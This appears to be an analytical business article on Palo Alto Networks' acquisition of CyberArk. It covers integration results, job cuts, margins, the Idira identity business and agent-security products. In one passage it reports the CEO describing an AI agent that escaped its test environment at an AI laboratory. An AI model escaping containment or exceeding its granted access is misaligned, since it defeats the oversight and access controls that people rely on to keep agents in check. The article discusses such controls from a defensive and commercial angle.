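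Calcalist doubted that CyberArk was ready for agents. In its view, no company had a product for agents ready for the market, and combining CyberArk's strength in human identities with Venafi's in machine identities did not create one. Matt Cohen, CyberArk's chief executive, said on the call that some competitors could only find and display identities, whereas CyberArk could also control them. That is an advantage, since listing agents doesn't stop them from doing damage. But Cohen was describing CyberArk's existing work with people and machines, and Arora was paying largely for what the company might do for agents.

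The sharpest attacks on platformization came from two competitors quoted by Calcalist. Shlomo Kramer, who runs the network security company Cato Networks, called it "IBMization" and said that no specialist security company had ever succeeded with several platforms at once. Nadav Zafrir, chief executive of the firewall maker Check Point, said that relying on one supplier makes an organisation vulnerable because the same development and intelligence teams are behind all the supplier's products. Both men's companies would lose sales if Arora succeeded, but Zafrir's point is especially relevant to identity. If one supplier provides both a bank's password vault and the software that watches for intruders, a single flaw could disable both.

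Kerravala answered this kind of criticism with the history of the firewall. Companies once bought firewalls, intrusion detection and private network connections separately, and now they buy them as one product. He also argued that AI makes large suppliers stronger, because they have more data to spot attacks with. The firewall example is a good one, but those products handled the same network traffic for the same team, and identity is further from the company's original business.

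Other supporters mostly endorsed the strategy, not the price. Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush called the deal a "strategic home run", according to TechIntelPro. Futurum's *Palo Alto Networks Makes Bold $25B Identity Play with CyberArk Deal* agreed with Arora that identity had reached an inflection point and that its separate branches needed to come together. Weiss also said the purchase made "a ton of sense" before he asked about the risk.

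That risk came mainly from size. KeyBanc's analysts suggested that large, disruptive mergers might be one reason earlier leaders in cybersecurity had faltered. By TechIntelPro's count, Arora had spent a little over $7 billion on other acquisitions since 2018, so CyberArk cost more than three times as much as all of them together. He told Weiss that his sales staff had already learned to sell three platforms, and that adding a fourth is easier than adding a second. He planned to speed up product development first, combine the sales teams next and leave finance and computer systems for later. The order is sensible, but his staff had learned by absorbing small companies, and CyberArk brought about 4,000 employees to a company of 16,000.

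Heath said he would think better of the deal if agents came into wide use with PAM at the centre of their security, and if CyberArk's products either sold well to existing Palo Alto Networks customers or worked smoothly with the company's other software. Faster subscription growth would also help, as would a clear path to a free cash flow margin above 37.5%, meaning more than 37.5 cents of spare cash from each dollar of revenue.

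## What the integration and the sales figures show

For the purchase to succeed, Palo Alto Networks had to keep CyberArk's customers, sell identity products to its own existing customers, raise CyberArk's profit margin, and extend privileged controls to ordinary employees and AI agents. Nine months after the deal closed, the evidence of success was strongest for the profit margin and weakest for the extension to AI agents.

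On 2 June 2026, Arora told analysts that CyberArk was his chance to prove that Palo Alto Networks can absorb a large company. He called this "existential for me" in the *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) because investors would trust him with more such purchases only if this one worked. He also said that CyberArk had beaten internal benchmarks in its first quarter under his control, but he did not disclose them, so outsiders cannot check the claim. He and his finance chief, Dipak Golechha, have since given some firmer figures.

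| | June 2026 call | September 2026 call | November 2026 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in identity revenue | No figure | 21% (year to July) | 23% (quarter to October) |
| Joint selling | About 1,000 customer engagements begun | More than 400 shared leads, more than 200 new customers | More than 100 new customers in the quarter |
| Raising CyberArk's margin to the group's level | Three to six months ahead of plan | Three to six months ahead of plan | On track to take about half the planned 18 to 24 months |

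### Keeping CyberArk's customers

When the deal closed, Palo Alto Networks promised existing customers "no disruption". Arora and Golechha did not say on any of these calls how many CyberArk customers had renewed, so revenue is the best guide to renewals.

Idira, the former CyberArk business, had revenue of $1.26 billion in the fiscal year to July 2026, up 21%, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). These figures are pro forma, so they count CyberArk's sales for both full years, including those before the purchase. Growth reached 23% in the quarter to October, according to the November transcript from Palo Alto Networks (2026). A business that was losing many customers would struggle to grow this fast, but some customers are on multi-year contracts, so unhappy ones may not have had a chance to leave yet.

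Idira seems to be growing more slowly than CyberArk did, at least partly because their revenue figures cover different businesses. CyberArk's revenue rose by a third in 2024, and its managers expected growth of about 35% in 2025, but those figures include Venafi, which CyberArk bought in late 2024. Idira's revenue leaves out CyberArk's certificate business, which came largely from Venafi and which Palo Alto Networks now counts under network security. That business brought in about $85 million between the closing and the end of July, or roughly $180 million a year. If Venafi added about $150 million to CyberArk's revenue in 2025 and very little in 2024, the rest of CyberArk was growing at about 20%.

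By that rough estimate, Idira has kept up CyberArk's earlier pace and may have slightly exceeded it. Arora told analysts in September that CyberArk was growing faster than it had alone. John DiFucci, a Guggenheim analyst who had followed CyberArk before the merger, said in June that its first results looked better than he had expected.

Growth of about 20% a year is also roughly what Palo Alto Networks needed to justify the purchase price. The forecast CyberArk's managers made before the deal implies revenue of about $1.5 billion for the year to July 2026. Idira and the certificate business together come to about $1.44 billion, excluding consulting and other professional services, which Palo Alto Networks reports separately, so the business is close to plan. For the year to July 2027, Golechha expects Idira's revenue to reach about $1.5 billion, a rise of just under 20%. The price was based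 on several years of growth at that rate, of which only the first has passed.

### Selling to Palo Alto Networks' customers

In the 1,000 engagements that Arora reported in June, the two sales teams worked on a customer together. These engagements were easy to arrange and did not have to lead to a sale. By September, joint selling had brought Idira more than 200 new customers who already bought from Palo Alto Networks. In November, Golechha said a quarter with just over 100 new customers was the best since the closing, so the earlier 200 must cover more than one quarter. The total was then a little over 300, or about 0.4% of Palo Alto Networks' nearly 70,000 network security customers.

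An IT services company signed a $72 million deal that included at least $10 million for Idira, and a financial institution signed an $83 million deal that included the largest identity contract in CyberArk's history. These deals show that some big customers will buy identity and network security together, and John Hurley of Optiv Security told CRN the same. He also called Idira a "thoughtful integration", but his company sells Palo Alto Networks products.

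The typical deal may be much smaller. In September, Brian Essex of JPMorgan asked Arora how large the new customers' contracts were and how many more customers he could reach. Arora talked about improved margins and plans for new products, but gave no figure for contract size or for the number of customers he could still reach.

### Job cuts and margins

Arora pledged in July 2025 to keep all of CyberArk's employees, according to CTech's *Palo Alto CEO on $25B CyberArk deal*. The day after the closing, Palo Alto Networks told hundreds of them by email that their jobs would end. CTech's *Palo Alto to cut over 500 CyberArk jobs* reports more than 500 job cuts out of almost 4,000 employees worldwide, while Globes' *700 CyberArk employees to lose jobs after $25b exit* reports 700. Both estimate that about 100 of the cuts were in Israel. The company would not give a number and said that the cuts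 affected a small part of the combined workforce, in overlapping roles.

Employees told Globes that the emails were impersonal and that some managers did not know beforehand which of their staff would lose their jobs. They said Palo Alto Networks was cutting about half of CyberArk's internal IT staff, as well as people in finance, human resources, marketing and sales. Many received three to 12 months' notice and had to hand over their work. Both outlets reported that the company spared research and development. That protects the products Arora bought, but the company was cutting sales staff just as it set out to sell those products more widely.

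The savings came quickly. Arora said in September that CyberArk's operating margin had risen by at least 1,000 basis points, or ten cents of profit per dollar of revenue. In June, Golechha had described lower cloud hosting costs, a review of more than 40 offices that came with the recent acquisitions, and about 300 IT suppliers that the company could do without. If Idira reaches the group's margin in half the planned time, it will do so between November 2026 and February 2027. Savings such as removing a duplicate finance department can be made only once, so later gains will have to come mainly from sales.

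These margins are adjusted to exclude share-based pay and merger costs. Under standard accounting rules, Palo Alto Networks lost $0.22 a share in the quarter to April 2026, the first that included CyberArk. It reported a net profit of $482 million for the quarter to October, but AktienCheck's *Palo-Alto-Networks-Aktie* (2026), a German report on the results, notes that $457 million of this was a one-off tax benefit. Profit before tax was about $25 million, and operating profit fell to $96 million from $309 million a year earlier.

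CyberArk is only partly responsible, because Palo Alto Networks bought several other companies in the same period, including Chronosphere, whose software monitors how computer systems are running. Cash flow held up better, with adjusted free cash flow at 38.4% of revenue in the year to July, above the 37.5% that the analyst Eric Heath had wanted to see.

### Idira and AI agents

Palo Alto Networks launched the Idira name in May 2026, before its main new products were on general sale. In June, Golechha listed "modern PAM", a version of privileged access management meant for all users, among Idira's innovations. In September, Arora said the company had just launched modern PAM and that any customer could now buy it. He hopes to move all of CyberArk's existing PAM customers to it. The move will test his belief that customers prefer a gradual upgrade to a replacement.

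The main product for agents, an identity provider, followed in the quarter to October. It establishes which agent is making a request and what that agent may do. Palo Alto Networks has connected it to a gateway in Prisma AIRS, its product range for securing AI systems. Agents' requests to models and tools pass through the gateway, so a company can check each one and withdraw an agent's access immediately. If the furniture maker's invoice agent requested fifty payments in a minute, the gateway could block them without waiting for a token to expire.

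Arora and Golechha gave no revenue or customer numbers for this product in November, when it was at most a few months old. In June, when DiFucci asked whether machine identity was taking hold yet, Arora had talked about the integration instead. Prisma AIRS, which Palo Alto Networks began selling before it owned CyberArk, had more than 1,000 customers and subscriptions worth nearly $170 million a year by November. Companies are paying to secure AI, but these sales don't show that they want CyberArk's controls for their agents.

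Arora conceded part of this in November, when he said that Idira was his company's only business without a direct link to the volume of AI traffic, and that the company was building agent features to create one. Lee Klarich, the product chief, said on the same call that writing code was the first use of AI to become fairly common in production, and that most other uses of agents were still experiments or pilots. Arora estimates that the identity market will change by August 2027.

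None of the three calls included an updated count of privileged users to compare with Arora's goal of 100 million. The number of new customers is a poor substitute because the plan depends mostly on how many employees, programs and agents each customer puts under control.

Arora has also changed what he says about agents. In June he said AI had erased the distinction between administrators and everyone else, because any identity might now reach sensitive systems. In September he described an agent that had escaped from its test environment at an AI laboratory, and blamed the failure to restrict its access. He called this "a fundamental identity crisis". But in November he said an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had taught him that fixed rules cannot anticipate everything an agent will do.

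Arora's answer is to train AI models that supervise other AI, and he agreed to pay $4.5 billion in shares for Applied Compute, which trains models for businesses. Idira's permissions are largely fixed rules. He still considers them necessary but no longer presents access control as enough, which brings him closer to the critics who pointed out its limits.

He also told Essex in September that securing agents and other non-human identities was "a whole new field where there is no established leader". He thinks CyberArk starts ahead, but this is a weaker claim than he made in 2025, when he paid a high price for an established leader. CyberArk's long record in PAM had not yet made it the leader in securing agents.

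### What the group's growth includes

Palo Alto Networks often highlights annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscription contracts in force on a given date. ARR from its newer products grew by 63% in the year to July 2026 and by 66% in the year to October. These figures are weak evidence of whether the deal worked, because each compares a total that includes contracts acquired with CyberArk and Chronosphere with a total from a year earlier that does not. Buying the two companies would have raised the growth rate even if neither had won a customer since.

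In June the company reported how much of its growth came from acquisitions. ARR had grown by 60% to $8.13 billion, including $1.63 billion from CyberArk and Chronosphere. Without them it had grown by 28%, so the two businesses accounted for more than half of the increase. Golechha then said the company would stop giving this split and report revenue for each line of business instead.

The company forecasts ARR growth of only 26% to 27% for the year to July 2027, when the prior-year total will also include both businesses. At least $100 million of the recent growth came from a single AI laboratory that was moving its monitoring to Chronosphere, which was unrelated to identity.

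### The share price and the effect of Mythos

When he announced the deal, Arora told Israeli reporters that shares in Palo Alto Networks and CyberArk would not be as low again for five years, according to CTech. Palo Alto Networks shares traded at $183.26 that day, but fell below that price within nine months. Between February and April 2026, the company bought back 6.8 million shares at an average of $147.69, about 19% less than on the day of the announcement.

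The shares then more than doubled. They averaged $337.16 over the 15 trading days used to price the Applied Compute deal, according to secwatch.observer's *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026). That average is 84% above the share price on the day of Arora's prediction.

CyberArk shareholders received cash and Palo Alto Networks shares in exchange for each CyberArk share. At the buyback price, that combination was worth about $370, slightly less than CyberArk's average share price before the offer. By November, it was worth about $787 to anyone who had kept the new shares.

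Neither the fall nor the recovery is a clean measure of the CyberArk deal. Arora said that investors had feared around the start of 2026 that AI would make security companies unnecessary. That changed after Anthropic released Mythos, an AI model that can find and exploit software flaws on its own. By early June, more than 1,200 customers had asked Palo Alto Networks for meetings. Arora told analysts in September that he had spent eight years trying to interest chief executives in security, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "did a phenomenal job" of it with Mythos.

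Most of this new demand was for finding and fixing software flaws. In November, Arora said that researchers were discovering serious flaws at nearly seven times the previous year's monthly rate, and that companies were using emergency funds to test their defences. These customers may also buy identity controls to limit what an attacker can reach after getting in, but they seldom buy these first.

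Revenue growth in each business supports this reading. Between the year to July and the quarter to October, growth in network security rose from 17% to 20%, although the certificate business contributed to both figures. In Cortex, the security operations business that now includes Chronosphere, growth rose from 25% to 53%, or 40% on a pro forma basis. Growth at Idira, the identity business, rose the least, from 21% to 23%, and some of that increase may also be due to Mythos. If the merger were driving the group's acceleration, identity growth should have risen the most.
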